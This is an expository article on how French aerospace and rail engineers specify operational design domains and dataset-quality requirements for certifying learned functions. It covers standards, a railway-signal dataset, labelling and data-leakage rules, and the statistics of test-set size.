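# Operational design domains and data-quality requirements in French machine-learning certification

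## Certification, learned functions and the operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a function, or a learned part of one. For a system that finds the runway with a camera, it might cover the distance and angle of the approach, the weather, and the markings on the ground. The term comes from the standards for automated driving. French aerospace, rail and defence engineers adopted it because the rules for certifying safety-critical software assume that someone wrote out the function's behaviour as instructions, which is not how machine learning (ML) produces functions. These engineers specify the conditions in which a learned function must work, then show that the data used to develop it cover those conditions.

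### What certification demands

Claire Pagetti of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA describes certification as the evaluation of an argument (Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*). The applicant has to convince an authority that a system, including its architecture and safeguards, complies with the regulations. The accepted way to do this is to follow mature standards.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that work on a large aeroplane starts from what the aircraft has to do, before anyone chooses equipment. Engineers ask what would happen if each function failed and grade the effect from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The grade helps them decide whether the system needs redundancy, and it determines the development assurance level, from E up to A, which sets how rigorously the developers must work. Loss of flight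 control is graded catastrophic, so no single failure may cause it, and its rate may not exceed one per billion flight hours.

Three industry standards govern the work below that level. Engineers follow ARP4754 to develop the aircraft's systems, capture their requirements and allocate them to parts. They follow DO-178C to develop and verify the software in those parts, and DO-254 to do the same for electronic hardware.

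Each level of requirements refines the one above it, until the requirements are precise enough for a programmer to implement. Suppose a system must warn the crew when cabin pressure drops below a limit. One software requirement sets the limit, another sets the delay before the warning, and a reviewer can point to the lines of code that implement each. This link between requirements and code, called traceability, exposes unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement. Verification then checks the finished part against the same requirements, and the authority judges the evidence.

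Railway developers follow EN 50126 for reliability and safety in general, EN 50128 for software and EN 50129 for safety-related electronics, and they assemble a safety case. An independent assessor examines it and may attach conditions to the system's operation. European rules allow three grounds for accepting a risk: compliance with a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in use, or an explicit risk analysis. The French form of the second is called GAME, "globally at least equivalent". An autonomous train that replaces a driver's eyes would therefore have to be at least as safe as today's railway. Delseny and colleagues found that EN 50128, as it stood in 2021, left little room for learned functions. The standard recognised artificial intelligence for prediction, maintenance and monitoring tasks, and only at the lowest safety integrity level.

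### From code to data

The learning these engineers hope to certify is mostly offline and supervised. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input *x* (an image, say) with a label *u* (the correct answer). They choose a family of functions *h*<sub>θ</sub>, such as neural networks of a given shape, where θ is the set of adjustable numbers. An algorithm changes θ to reduce the error between the function's outputs and the labels. The developers then freeze θ and install the trained function.

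Engineers can still trace the code in such a system to the requirement to compute the network. But the same code could run a network that recognises runways or one that recognises dogs, depending on the values of θ. There are often millions of these values, and engineers cannot trace any single one to a requirement. Delseny and colleagues attribute the behaviour of a classical algorithm to its instructions and that of a learned one to data. The learned function is also statistical, so its developers expect some wrong outputs even when the engineering is free of mistakes.

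Their white paper suggests treating the training data as the detailed requirements of a learned component. That restores something like the old chain, but a gap in the data then becomes a missing requirement that no one can find by reading code.

Aviation already certifies components that resemble learned functions in some ways, but Delseny and colleagues found that neither of two such precedents transfers easily. The first is the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Like a learned function, it depends on empirical data and produces uncertain estimates, but it has few inputs and contains a model of the physics, and a dedicated standard prescribes its tests. The second is the commercial processor, which is so complex that certification engineers treat it partly as a black box. However, it accepts only a strictly defined set of instructions and has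 usually run in a great many other devices beforehand. In both cases, engineers know quite precisely what inputs the component can receive. They lack that assurance for a camera in the open air, and an ODD is an attempt to provide it.

The standards committees reached a similar view of the existing rules. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the current aerospace standards against a typical ML development process, as groundwork for a new standard.

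### Where the ODD came from

SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, introduced the ODD. It defines the term as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically design a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Level 0 has no automation and therefore no ODD, Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD, and Level 5 has an unlimited one.

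The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in June 2020, is an example of such limits. It confined the system to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic, at no more than 60 km/h, all conditions that a driver can check.

Most domains are harder to define. Heyn and colleagues (2022) complain in *Setting AI in context* that the SAE definition leaves much room for interpretation about what belongs in an ODD and how to argue that one is complete. Standards bodies have tried to add structure. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites a British taxonomy from August 2020 and an international standard, ISO 34503, from August 2023. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), ISO 34503 applies to driving systems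 at Levels 3 and 4 and sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real-world conditions that a system may encounter. The ODD is a written specification and cannot cover all of these conditions, so *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats the target domain as a superset of the ODD. The paper draws two duties from the standard. Designers should bring the ODD as close to the target domain as they can, and they must make sure that the system operates only inside the ODD and switches off elsewhere. These duties conflict somewhat, since a narrow ODD is easier to specify and test but leaves the system switched off more of the time.

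The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the SAE definition for aircraft. SAE's definition applies to "a given driving automation system or feature thereof", while the one in EASA's March 2024 guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, applies to "a given AI/ML constituent". An ML constituent is a level between the system and its individual hardware and software items. It groups one or more items that contain learned models with the conventional items that process data before and after them. Engineers derive each constituent's ODD from the *operational domain* of the whole product, which is all the foreseeable conditions in which the product must work.

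According to EASA's *Concept Paper*, two levels are needed because the operating conditions that aircraft makers already record are too coarse for choosing training data. For instance, an aircraft flies in mist, but the constituent receives only pixels, so someone has to translate mist into terms such as brightness and contrast. EASA's ODD gives each operating parameter a distribution as well as a range. It also records dependencies between parameters, because the sensible range of one may depend on the value of another, as air temperature depends on altitude.

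An ODD is much harder to define for some inputs than for others. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) includes the case of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system in which small neural networks replace large lookup tables. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and its ODD is a range for each. For runway detection, Cappi and colleagues could at first describe the domain only as the infinite set of images visible during a landing, a description they called unexploitable. Werner and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, observe that ODD definitions are central to EASA's approach, but that developers have no further guidance on how to produce them.

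### Three datasets

Once engineers have an ODD, they need data from it for three purposes. They use the training dataset to fit the model's parameters, the θ above, and the validation dataset to tune design choices that training does not change, such as the number of layers in a network. They keep the test dataset separate and use it to measure the final performance. Readers from aviation may misread "validation", which in their field means checking that the requirements themselves are right.

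Separating training data from test data matters because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. Delseny and colleagues attribute part of a model's error to the training set being only a sample of the possible inputs, since a different sample would have produced a different model. Developers who adjust a design after looking at the test results also weaken the test, because they have begun to fit the model to it.

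### The bodies involved

Several overlapping bodies did the work. DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a French-Canadian research project whose French partners are IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute in Toulouse, and ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in the same city. DEEL's certification workgroup began in April 2019 and held 48 sessions in which, according to Pagetti, certification and ML specialists taught each other their fields. Engineers or researchers from Airbus, Thales, the engine maker Safran, the national railway SNCF, ONERA and the defence procurement agency DGA contributed to the workgroup's 2021 white paper. ANITI has a research chair on certification, with members from ONERA and Airbus. Confiance.ai is a French programme on trustworthy industrial AI led by another institute, IRT SystemX, and ActuIA reported its partnership with EUROCAE, the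 European body for aviation equipment standards. EUROCAE announced its working group on AI, WG-114, in June 2019 (EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019)). WG-114 and SAE's G-34 committee are jointly drafting an ML standard for aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. By 2021 WG-114 had one co-chair from Airbus and one from Thales, and Thales also led a sub-group (speakers' list in Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), *EUROCAE WG114*). ONERA researchers contributed to the draft standard through the ANITI chair.

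### The assurance argument

An applicant who cannot trace behaviour to code can instead offer a four-step argument, which begins with the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers specify which parameters matter, along with their ranges and distributions. EASA calls a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for adequate data. Mistakes in the ODD are hard to notice later. If nobody lists a wet runway as a condition, nobody sets out to collect pictures of wet runways or test on them, so the test results do not show the omission.

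The second step is to show that the data cover the domain. Engineers turn the ODD into data quality requirements (DQRs), which are verifiable conditions on a dataset, such as a range or distribution for one parameter. French engineers wrote their first dataset specifications of this kind for railway signals in 2020. The underlying idea comes from sampling statistics, where the dataset is the sample and the ODD defines the population. Delseny and colleagues accept that no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, so they would restrict the use of the model where the ODD is not fully known.

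The applicant then shows that the model performs on the test data. This gives an error rate from a finite sample, which applies in service only if the inputs there follow the same distribution. The rate must also be low enough for the risk that the system can tolerate. Delseny and colleagues argue that where the model's uncertainty is well above that risk, more rigorous software engineering is irrelevant and the designers need a safeguard that is independent of the model. A camera-based detector held to a limit of one loss in a billion flight hours would very likely need such a safeguard.

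All of this evidence concerns inputs from inside the ODD, so the last step is to keep the system there. EASA intends the ODD to guide both the selection of data during development and their monitoring in operation. A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs in service and can reject unreliable ones or trigger a fallback. For ACAS Xu, checking the inputs means comparing a few numbers with their permitted ranges, but a monitor for a camera has to determine from the image itself whether the specified conditions hold. A check against the written ODD also cannot catch a condition that the engineers left out in the first step.

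## Specifying and verifying a dataset for railway signals, 2020

French certification engineers first worked through a dataset specification for a camera that reads trackside railway signals. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) explains how to specify the camera's images and how to check that a dataset meets the specification. Its seven authors came from Safran, Thales, SNCF and the automotive supplier Continental, and did the work in the DEEL certification workgroup. The paper demonstrates a process but reports no results from a trained model, so it offers no evidence that training on such a dataset makes a model read signals more reliably.

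### What existing standards require of data

Safety-critical systems relied on databases long before machine learning. An aircraft's flight management system uses a navigation database, and the companies that prepare such databases follow DO-200B, the aviation standard for processing aeronautical data. The standard calls for three sets of requirements. Data quality requirements cover accuracy, resolution, assurance level (confidence that nothing has corrupted the data), traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The FAA, the US regulator, lists the same seven properties in its guidance, *AC 20 153B*. Data processing requirements cover the procedure and matters such as staff competence, tool qualification and cybersecurity. Quality management requirements cover the reviews and audits that check compliance with the other two sets. Picard and colleagues point out that DO-200B governs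 how people handle data between its origin and its use, and that compliance is not evidence about the data themselves.

The railway software standard, EN 50128, has a chapter on application data, which configure general-purpose software for a particular installation. Developers write a preparation plan to ensure that these data are complete, correct and compatible with each other. For the two highest safety integrity levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard highly recommends formal proof. Proof is possible because the data have a strict structure. For example, if they describe the track layout as a graph of areas, engineers can prove that every area can be reached from every other.

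Picard and colleagues consider this general approach sound for learned functions too, but they find that training data differ from a database in several ways. A navigation database influences where an aircraft goes, but the code still defines everything the system can do, and engineers can verify some properties from the code alone. In machine learning, the data largely determine the behaviour. Engineers can also derive a database's requirements from its function. For example, how accurate an airport map's runway positions must be depends on how accurate the aircraft's trajectory must be and on the algorithm that computes the trajectory. Engineers cannot easily derive requirements for training images this way, because the algorithm itself is learned from the data.

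Completeness changes most. In a navigation database it means that no required item is missing, which an auditor can check against a list, such as all the runways and taxiways of every airport in France. A camera in the open air can produce an effectively infinite number of images, so Picard and colleagues replace the list with a statistical criterion based on sampling.

The railway standards have since changed, but they still do not adequately cover learned functions. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, replaced EN 50128 and kept its chapter on application data and its table of data preparation techniques. The Austrian edition, OVE's *Bahnanwendungen* (2024), allows the older standard only until 30 October 2026. A draft amendment would clarify the AI provisions without changing the technical requirements. Its notice, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), gives the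 reason that AI standards for safety-critical fields such as railways are still in their early stages.

### A camera in place of the driver's eyes

On French main lines, drivers read coloured lights beside the track. A yellow light typically warns that the next signal is red, so the driver can brake in time. *FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020) gives a stopping distance of about 500 metres for a ten-car passenger train travelling at 100 km/h. Signals keep a safe distance between trains while still making good use of the line.

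Picard and colleagues chose a system that would take over reading railway signals. The camera has to work by day and night, in varied weather and on different lines, even when signals are damaged or partly hidden. They kept the system vision-based so that railways would not have to change much of their trackside equipment. The machine-learning component receives one colour image and a box marking the signal, and estimates the signal's state. The wider architecture has two redundant channels because signalling is rated SIL 4, roughly equivalent to development assurance level A in aviation.

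For SIL 4, the tolerable rate is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for each function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom (2026), compares this with 80–99% accuracy, the usual target for learned models. The two figures measure different things, but they can be roughly compared. If a train passed twenty signals an hour and its camera misread 1% of them, it would misread one every five hours. That is about 20 million times the tolerable rate, although many of the errors would only delay the train, as when the system mistakes a green light for red, and the second channel would catch others.

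### Three documents and three experts

Picard and colleagues divide the rules and checks among three documents. The **Dataset Definition Standard** contains general rules for any learned system. It defines each quality attribute, explains why it matters for safety, and gives recommendations. The first version has around 50 recommendations. One is to collect data with equipment as close as possible to the equipment in service, and to justify any difference. Another is to include each class in the proportion that occurs in operation, although developers may justify a deliberate imbalance that pushes the system towards safe errors. Others cover labels, dataset splits and test set size.

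The **Dataset Requirement Specification** contains the rules for one system. Some come from the system's requirements, such as the requirement to work day and night. Others are general rules adapted to that system. For a signal reader, the rule about equipment might become a requirement to use a particular camera at the driver's eye level.

The **Dataset Verification Plan** gives a check for every rule in the specification. Where possible, the check is a program, which can examine every image and run again each time the dataset grows. Where only a person can judge, the plan specifies how to sample the images, what skills and tools the inspectors need, and how they should decide. Engineers must write the plan before anyone collects data, because a check may need information that training does not, such as where each picture was taken, and that information may be impossible to recover later.

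In December 2020, the group published the general rules in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020). The document contains 44 numbered recommendations, and the group calls it a work in progress. Picard and colleagues write of foreseeable conditions, whereas the published standard requires developers to define an ODD and to make the training and test data traceable to it. A dataset used to measure operational performance must contain the operating conditions in the proportions expected in service, but a training dataset may over-represent difficult or critical situations, such as take-off and landing for an aircraft.

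Picard and colleagues want three kinds of expert to work on these documents together. The application expert is mainly responsible for representativeness and, for this system, would know how drivers read signals and what happens when they misread one. The acquisition expert understands the camera and everything that can disturb it, including image compression. This role is partly a response to the common habit of building datasets from off-the-shelf data or with off-the-shelf acquisition systems, which the paper calls bad practice. The machine-learning expert looks after the statistical quality of the dataset and adapts the general rules to the application.

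### Validity, completeness and innocuity

If a dataset serves as part of a specification, it should have the properties that engineers expect of any requirement. Picard and colleagues discuss three of these properties. *Validity* means that every input-output pair complies with the intended function. A picture of a red signal labeled "green" is in effect a wrong requirement, so someone has to validate the pairs before training begins.

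*Completeness* means that the dataset represents all the conditions that engineers can foresee in service. Much of the work is turning ordinary words into measurable parameters. Picard and colleagues suggest reading "day and night" as a range of light levels or a range of elevations of the sun. These can differ, since a tunnel is dark even at noon. Most parameters do not appear in the system requirements. The paper gives the phase of the moon as an example.

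*Innocuity* means that the dataset specifies nothing beyond the intended function, or that the developers can show that any extra function does not harm safety. Cappi and colleagues illustrate unintended bias with a dataset in which every cat sits indoors beside a food bowl and every dog stands outside against a green background. These pictures also specify a function that distinguishes indoors from outdoors, and a model could score well by learning that function instead. Picard and colleagues offer no procedure for checking innocuity. A simple one seems unlikely to work, since Cappi and colleagues concede that such biases are generally very difficult to detect just by looking at the data.

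### From the lamp to the sensor

Picard and colleagues start with field experience to find the parameters that matter. Drivers know that speed affects how well they recognise a signal, and changes in contrast may affect them too. Picard and colleagues include both parameters, even though they may matter much less to a model. Parameters that matter to a model but not to drivers are more troublesome. Temperature has no obvious effect on how a driver reads a signal, but it may affect a learned function, for example by adding noise to the camera's image.

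The paper proposes a systematic analysis to reduce the risk of overlooking anything in the surroundings that could change the image the function works from. Engineers follow the light from the lamp to the sensor and examine each element on the way. They also examine the mechanical links that determine how the camera sits relative to the signal. The camera is fixed to the train, the train runs on the track, and the track and the signal both stand on the ground.

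Harb and colleagues filmed railway signals for FRSign, a public dataset made by the research institute IRT SystemX with SNCF and Alstom. Most of the signals used LEDs that pulse 100 times a second, too fast for a driver to notice. If the camera's exposure was shorter than one pulse, a steady light appeared to blink in the video. Steady yellow and blinking yellow are different signals on French railways, so the researchers had to lengthen the exposure.

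Rain, fog and dirt on the windscreen can blur or hide the signal's light before it reaches the camera. Vibration at the camera also matters, so Harb and colleagues avoided mounting theirs near the engine. On banked track, the train leans and the signal appears at a different angle in the image. Picard and colleagues would list all such parameters in the specification.

Cappi and colleagues include a partial table of environmental conditions for railway signals, each with a few coarse levels. For example, fog may be strong, low or absent, and the sun may be in front of the train, behind it or to the side. The possible obstructions include birds, plastic bags and flying tarpaulins. Even without the obstructions and stray light sources, the table has 15 variables, whose levels form about 4.7 million combinations. That is about 45 times the number of images in FRSign, though some combinations,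 such as heavy snow in a tunnel, cannot occur.

The table also draws heavily on human eyesight. For example, it includes the rate at which the light changes, and the reason given is the pupil reflex, though a camera's automatic exposure may lag in a similar way. The table omits the bank angle of the track and the vibration of the camera, both of which Picard and colleagues name.

An optical-path analysis identifies what can change an image, but not which changes affect the model's predictions, and engineers may not have chosen a model when they write the specification. Picard and colleagues therefore suggest refining the specification and the model together. The analysis is also better suited to finding disturbances than shortcuts, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer and that a model uses instead of the lamp.

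There is some evidence of such a shortcut in FRSign. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2025) trained three networks on its images to recognise six classes of signal, and they reached test accuracies of 85%, 90% and 92%. Fel then computed attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. For red, yellow and violet signals, the maps highlighted the lamps. For correctly classified white signals, they highlighted areas away from the lamps, in no consistent place. Fel tentatively suggests that the network used the outline of the light. The data may have encouraged this, because FRSign includes direction indicators that show only white lights, so a network could use the shape of the panel to identify the colour. Attribution maps are imperfect estimates, so the finding is suggestive at best. A driver asked what makes a white light hard to see would be unlikely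 to mention the shape of the panel, but a specification would have to control colour and panel type together to prevent this shortcut.

### Checking the sun's elevation

Picard and colleagues describe in detail how to check the distribution of sun elevation in the dataset. The sun's elevation changes the shadows and can cause flare, so the Dataset Requirement Specification includes a histogram of the share of images that should fall into each elevation band. A program uses an astronomy library to calculate the sun's elevation from each image's GPS position and time, then counts the images in each band. It compares the resulting histogram with the specified one, and the error for each band must not exceed 10%.

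The paper does not explain whether the 10% tolerance is in percentage points or relative to the specified share. Suppose the specification requires 30% of images to be in one band and the program finds 22%. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the dataset passes if the tolerance is in percentage points. If the tolerance is relative to the specified 30%, the dataset fails, because the shortfall is about 27%. The program stores the tolerance as 0.1, which fits either reading.

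The choice between a tolerance in percentage points and a relative one matters most for rare conditions. With a tolerance in percentage points, a band specified at 8% would pass with no images in it. A relative tolerance would require between 7.2% and 8.8%, which protects rare conditions much better but is harder to meet in a small dataset. In a random sample of 1,000 images, chance alone would often push the band outside those limits.

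Even with a strict tolerance, the program can miss gaps in a dataset. It calculates the sun's position, which is only a rough guide to the light that reached the camera, so cloud and tunnels need their own parameters. It also checks only one parameter, so it could accept a dataset that has the right share of images with a low sun and the right share with the sun ahead of the train, but none with a low sun ahead of the train, when flare is likely to be worst.

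Picard and colleagues cite FRSign to illustrate the task, but they do not report running the check on a dataset. FRSign's 105,352 images come from 393 video sequences, which Harb and colleagues filmed on one stretch of line south-east of Paris. The published records give the date and time of each sequence but no GPS position, so the program could not run as written. An engineer could get a close approximation by using one fixed point on the line. Weather would be a bigger problem, because Harb and colleagues list rain, snow and fog among the conditions they still hoped to film. They also hoped to film railways in the rest of the country.

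Public data was still scarce in 2026, when *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* described the available railway datasets as limited in size and representativeness. A German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, gives railways their own definition of an ODD, but Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways still use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical.

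## Labels, dataset splits and the size of the test set, 2020–2021

Wrong labels, or test images that are near copies of the training images, can make a dataset poor evidence even if it contains the right images in the right proportions. The *Dataset Definition Standard*, by Cappi and colleagues, gives 13 recommendations on labels, five on splitting the data, and a formula for the number of test images needed to support a claimed error rate.

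### Rules for labelling

For a railway signal, the true value is the state of the lamp when the camera took the picture, but annotators labelling the images may have only the picture to judge from. The standard requires developers to assess the annotators' ability and give them instructions validated by experts in the field. Experts then check the labels on a representative subset, since checking every label in a large dataset is often too tedious and costly.

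Cappi and colleagues also describe the common shortcut of training the model first and then rechecking the labels of the images on which it did worst. This assumes that most labels are correct. It can find labels that differ from the model's predictions, but it misses wrong labels that the model has learned to reproduce.

The same object must get the same label every time it appears. Some images have no clear label, for example when glare washes out a lamp or a pole hides half of it. Experts have to look for such cases, and the annotation instructions must explain how to treat them. The standard favours human labelling for ambiguous images, because people can discuss them with an expert. If developers use automatic labelling instead, they have to check how the whole workflow handles ambiguity.

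Other rules in the standard are meant to prevent errors caused by habit. Someone who has just labelled 200 green signals may label the next one green without looking closely. Databases often store similar images together, so developers must assign images to annotators at random and check any series of identical labels. Each label must also be traceable to the person who made it, so that if an annotator turns out to confuse two signals, the developers can find the rest of that person's work.

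Assigning individual frames at random can separate neighbouring frames, which is a problem for railway signals. Steady yellow and blinking yellow can look the same in a single frame, so an annotator needs the neighbouring frames to tell them apart. Assigning whole sequences at random would be a reasonable compromise.

### How wrong labels limit the evidence

Suppose that 50 labels in a test dataset of 10,000 images are wrong. A perfect model would have a measured error rate of 0.5%, because its correct outputs would not match those 50 labels. The developers could not tell from the score alone whether the model or the labels were wrong.

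Wrong labels can also hide failures. If annotators consistently label dirty yellow lamps as white in both the training and test sets, a model that learns the same mistake will appear to make no errors on those lamps. Demonstrating an error rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires labels that are wrong much less often than that.

Recent evidence suggests that public datasets often fall short of this. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) describes running software that checks for nine kinds of error on OSDaR23, a German railway dataset whose labels people had already checked by hand. The software found 35,931 errors among 1,651,208 labels and label attributes, or 2.18%. Some were inconsistencies, such as a pole labelled "structured" in one camera view and "solid" in another. Many such errors might not matter to a particular function. However,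 the software reads only the annotation files, not the images, so it cannot detect unlabelled objects. Freund and colleagues also warn that checking a poorly chosen sample can seriously misjudge a dataset's quality, which is a risk for the expert check in the French standard.

Missing labels are the main problem in driving datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used datasets and had at least 11 people judge each object. They estimate that the original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, two street-scene datasets. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset marks as "don't care".

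The figures are much lower when the count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed. Missing labels then amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes, and wrong classes to 1.2% and 0.1% respectively. The wrong-class figures are the relevant ones for the French signal reader, which receives a box around the signal and only has to classify it. Even 0.1% wrong labels would be far too many to demonstrate an error rate of one in a million.

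The measured rate of label errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which covers pedestrians in part of KITTI, the number of label errors ranges from 4% to 76% of the original number of labels, depending on how small an object may be and how sure the annotators must be. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts on automotive perception and identified 18 recurring types of error, including ambiguous instructions and disagreement between annotators. One expert recalled uncertainty over whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter.

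Penquitt and colleagues also tested methods for finding label errors automatically. The best method, which was close to the shortcut in the French standard, took the objects that a detector had found but nobody had labelled and ranked them by the detector's confidence. On Cityscapes, at its best setting, it found 44% of the label errors, and 72% of its alerts were false. The new labels left the detectors' ranking largely intact, which is reassuring for researchers comparing models, but they changed the detectors' scores, and certification depends on the error rate itself.

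### Keeping the test images new

The French standard prohibits any overlap between the training and test datasets, and the test dataset must stay secret until the developers have fully validated the model. The testers decide how much they can tell the people who train the model without biasing the test. If the testers revealed that the model does badly in tunnels, for example, the trainers would add tunnel images, and the next score on the same test dataset would partly measure how well they had used the hint.

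Datasets can overlap even when they have no identical files in common. If developers make altered copies of an image to enlarge the dataset, the copies have to stay in the same set as the original. Video is more difficult because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Picard and colleagues warn that splitting such frames between the training and test datasets can make the assessment over-optimistic, a problem known as data leakage.

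Splitting video frames at random can put almost identical images in both the training and test datasets. The railway-signal dataset FRSign, for example, averages 268 images per video sequence. If an engineer randomly assigns 20% of the images to the test dataset and trains on the rest, both neighbours of a test image will also be in the test dataset only 4% of the time. About 96% of the test images would therefore have an almost identical neighbour in the training dataset. A model can then score well by memorising the background, as *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) explains for drone video.

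Leakage can have a large effect on test scores. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) compares two ways of splitting images from cameras used to monitor rubbish in rivers. With a random split, a small detector scored 0.672 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers grouped similar images to prevent leakage and retrained the detector, it scored 0.261. The new split also changed which images were in the test set, which may explain some of the drop.

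*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) suggests that test scores can still be inflated when engineers follow the wording of the French rule, which warns against separating consecutive frames, by training on the first part of each video and testing on the rest. For a network that separates an object's own colour from the lighting, the image quality score, where higher is better, was 17.65 decibels with randomly split frames, 17.28 with a chronological split and 16.16 when the test used entirely separate scenes. The chronological split thus removed only about a quarter of the inflation.

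Even keeping whole sequences together may not make the training and test sets independent for railway signals. The FRSign researchers filmed on one stretch of line, so the same signal and background could appear in sequences from different days. Cappi and colleagues define two datasets as independent if nobody could predict the data in one from the other. Meeting that definition seems to require splitting by signal, or even by line.

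Leakage still happens in industry. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner describes pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, with 70% for training and 30% for validation. One warning sign of leakage mentioned in the interviews was unexpectedly high performance in scenarios with little data. The members of the verification group said they had never come across leakage, but they may just not have noticed it.

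### How many test images are enough

The standard's last recommendation, REC 44, concerns the size of the test dataset. Let *p* be the true probability that the model misclassifies an image in operation, *p̂* the error rate on *n* test images, and δ the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

*p* ≤ *p̂* + √(2*p̂* ln(1/δ)/*n*) + 2 ln(1/δ)/*n*

This follows from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far the average of many independent trials can differ from its expected value. For *n* independent images, the measured rate falls below *p* − √(2*p* ln(1/δ)/*n*) with probability at most δ. Solving for *p* and rounding up slightly gives the formula. The square-root term accounts for sampling noise, and the final term remains even if the model makes no errors.

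With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 6/*n* if the model makes no errors. It therefore takes about 6,000 images to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 6 million to support one below 1 in a million. A single error in the 6,000 images raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. If the model gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong, the measured rate is 1% and the bound is about 1.3%.

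The formula is somewhat cautious, since an exact calculation for the case with no errors needs only about half as many images. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from about 6,000 images to about 14,000. Lowering the error rate has a larger effect, as a rate ten times lower needs ten times as many images.

Developers could avoid collecting so many separate test images if they bounded the operational error from the training error, but Delseny and colleagues call this approach theoretically correct and practically intractable. The classical theorem they work through has a margin that grows with the model's complexity. For a deep network with a complexity of 100,000 on the theorem's scale, a margin of 1 in 100,000 would require around 10<sup>15</sup> training images. The bound in REC 44 does not depend on the model's complexity, provided that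 the developers fix the model before the test.

The bound depends on the test images being independent. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on any of FRSign made no errors on the whole dataset. If all 105,352 images were independent, the bound would be about 1 in 17,600. But frames from one sequence are hardly independent. If each sequence counts as a single trial, *n* is 393 and the bound is about 1.5%.

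The images must also come from the distribution that the system will meet in operation. If heavy fog makes up 1% of operation, a test dataset of 6,000 images should contain about 60 with heavy fog. A model that makes no errors on all 6,000 has an upper bound on its error rate of 1 in 1,000 overall, but only 1 in 10 in heavy fog. Testers can add foggy images to examine that condition separately, and the standard encourages extra tests for difficult cases. They cannot pool those images with the rest and apply the formula, because the mixture would no longer match operation.

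Wrong labels also limit how low the error bound can go. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, adding images to the test dataset brings a perfect model's error bound closer to 0.5% but not below it.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

Safety requirements usually limit failures per hour, while the formula gives errors per image. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how often the system has to make a decision. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is wrong once in 1,000 images. It would fail 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it might meet an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it might meet one every hour.

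If a train passes 20 signals an hour and reads each from a single image, an error rate of one in a million images gives one error every 50,000 hours. That hourly rate is 2,000 times the SIL 4 limit. If every error were dangerous and the second channel caught none, demonstrating the SIL 4 rate by testing alone would take about 12 billion independent images without an error.

A camera also takes many images of each signal, which makes it harder to convert an error rate per image into a failure rate. Combining several images can correct an isolated mistake, but it helps much less when glare spoils them all. Similarly, in aviation, engineers can't derive a failure rate per flight hour from an error rate per image until they know how many images each approach involves and how errors in successive images are related. In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu,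 Bonnin and colleagues (2022) used examples from the railway and automotive industries to show that learned models were far from meeting safety objectives. They examined several ways to reduce the error rate, such as combining successive images and allowing a model to return no classification.

### Which dataset has to be representative

The formula is useful only if the test dataset follows the operating distribution. In their 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues leave open how to prove that a dataset represents the ODD for a given use, how to measure representativeness (especially for images and text), and which of the training, validation and test datasets should be representative.

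Because nobody can prove that a sample represents an unknown population, the white paper focuses on how engineers collect the sample. They define the population and their objectives, write a sampling plan, and look for errors it might introduce. For example, they might divide the ODD into day and night and sample at random within each, in proportion to the system's operating time. The final check can expose a bad plan, but passing it does not prove that the plan is good.

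The paper points to a method from ecology for choosing the sample size, in which researchers keep sampling a habitat until they stop finding new species. Engineers could similarly keep filming new journeys until they stop finding new kinds of obstruction, although they might still miss very rare ones.

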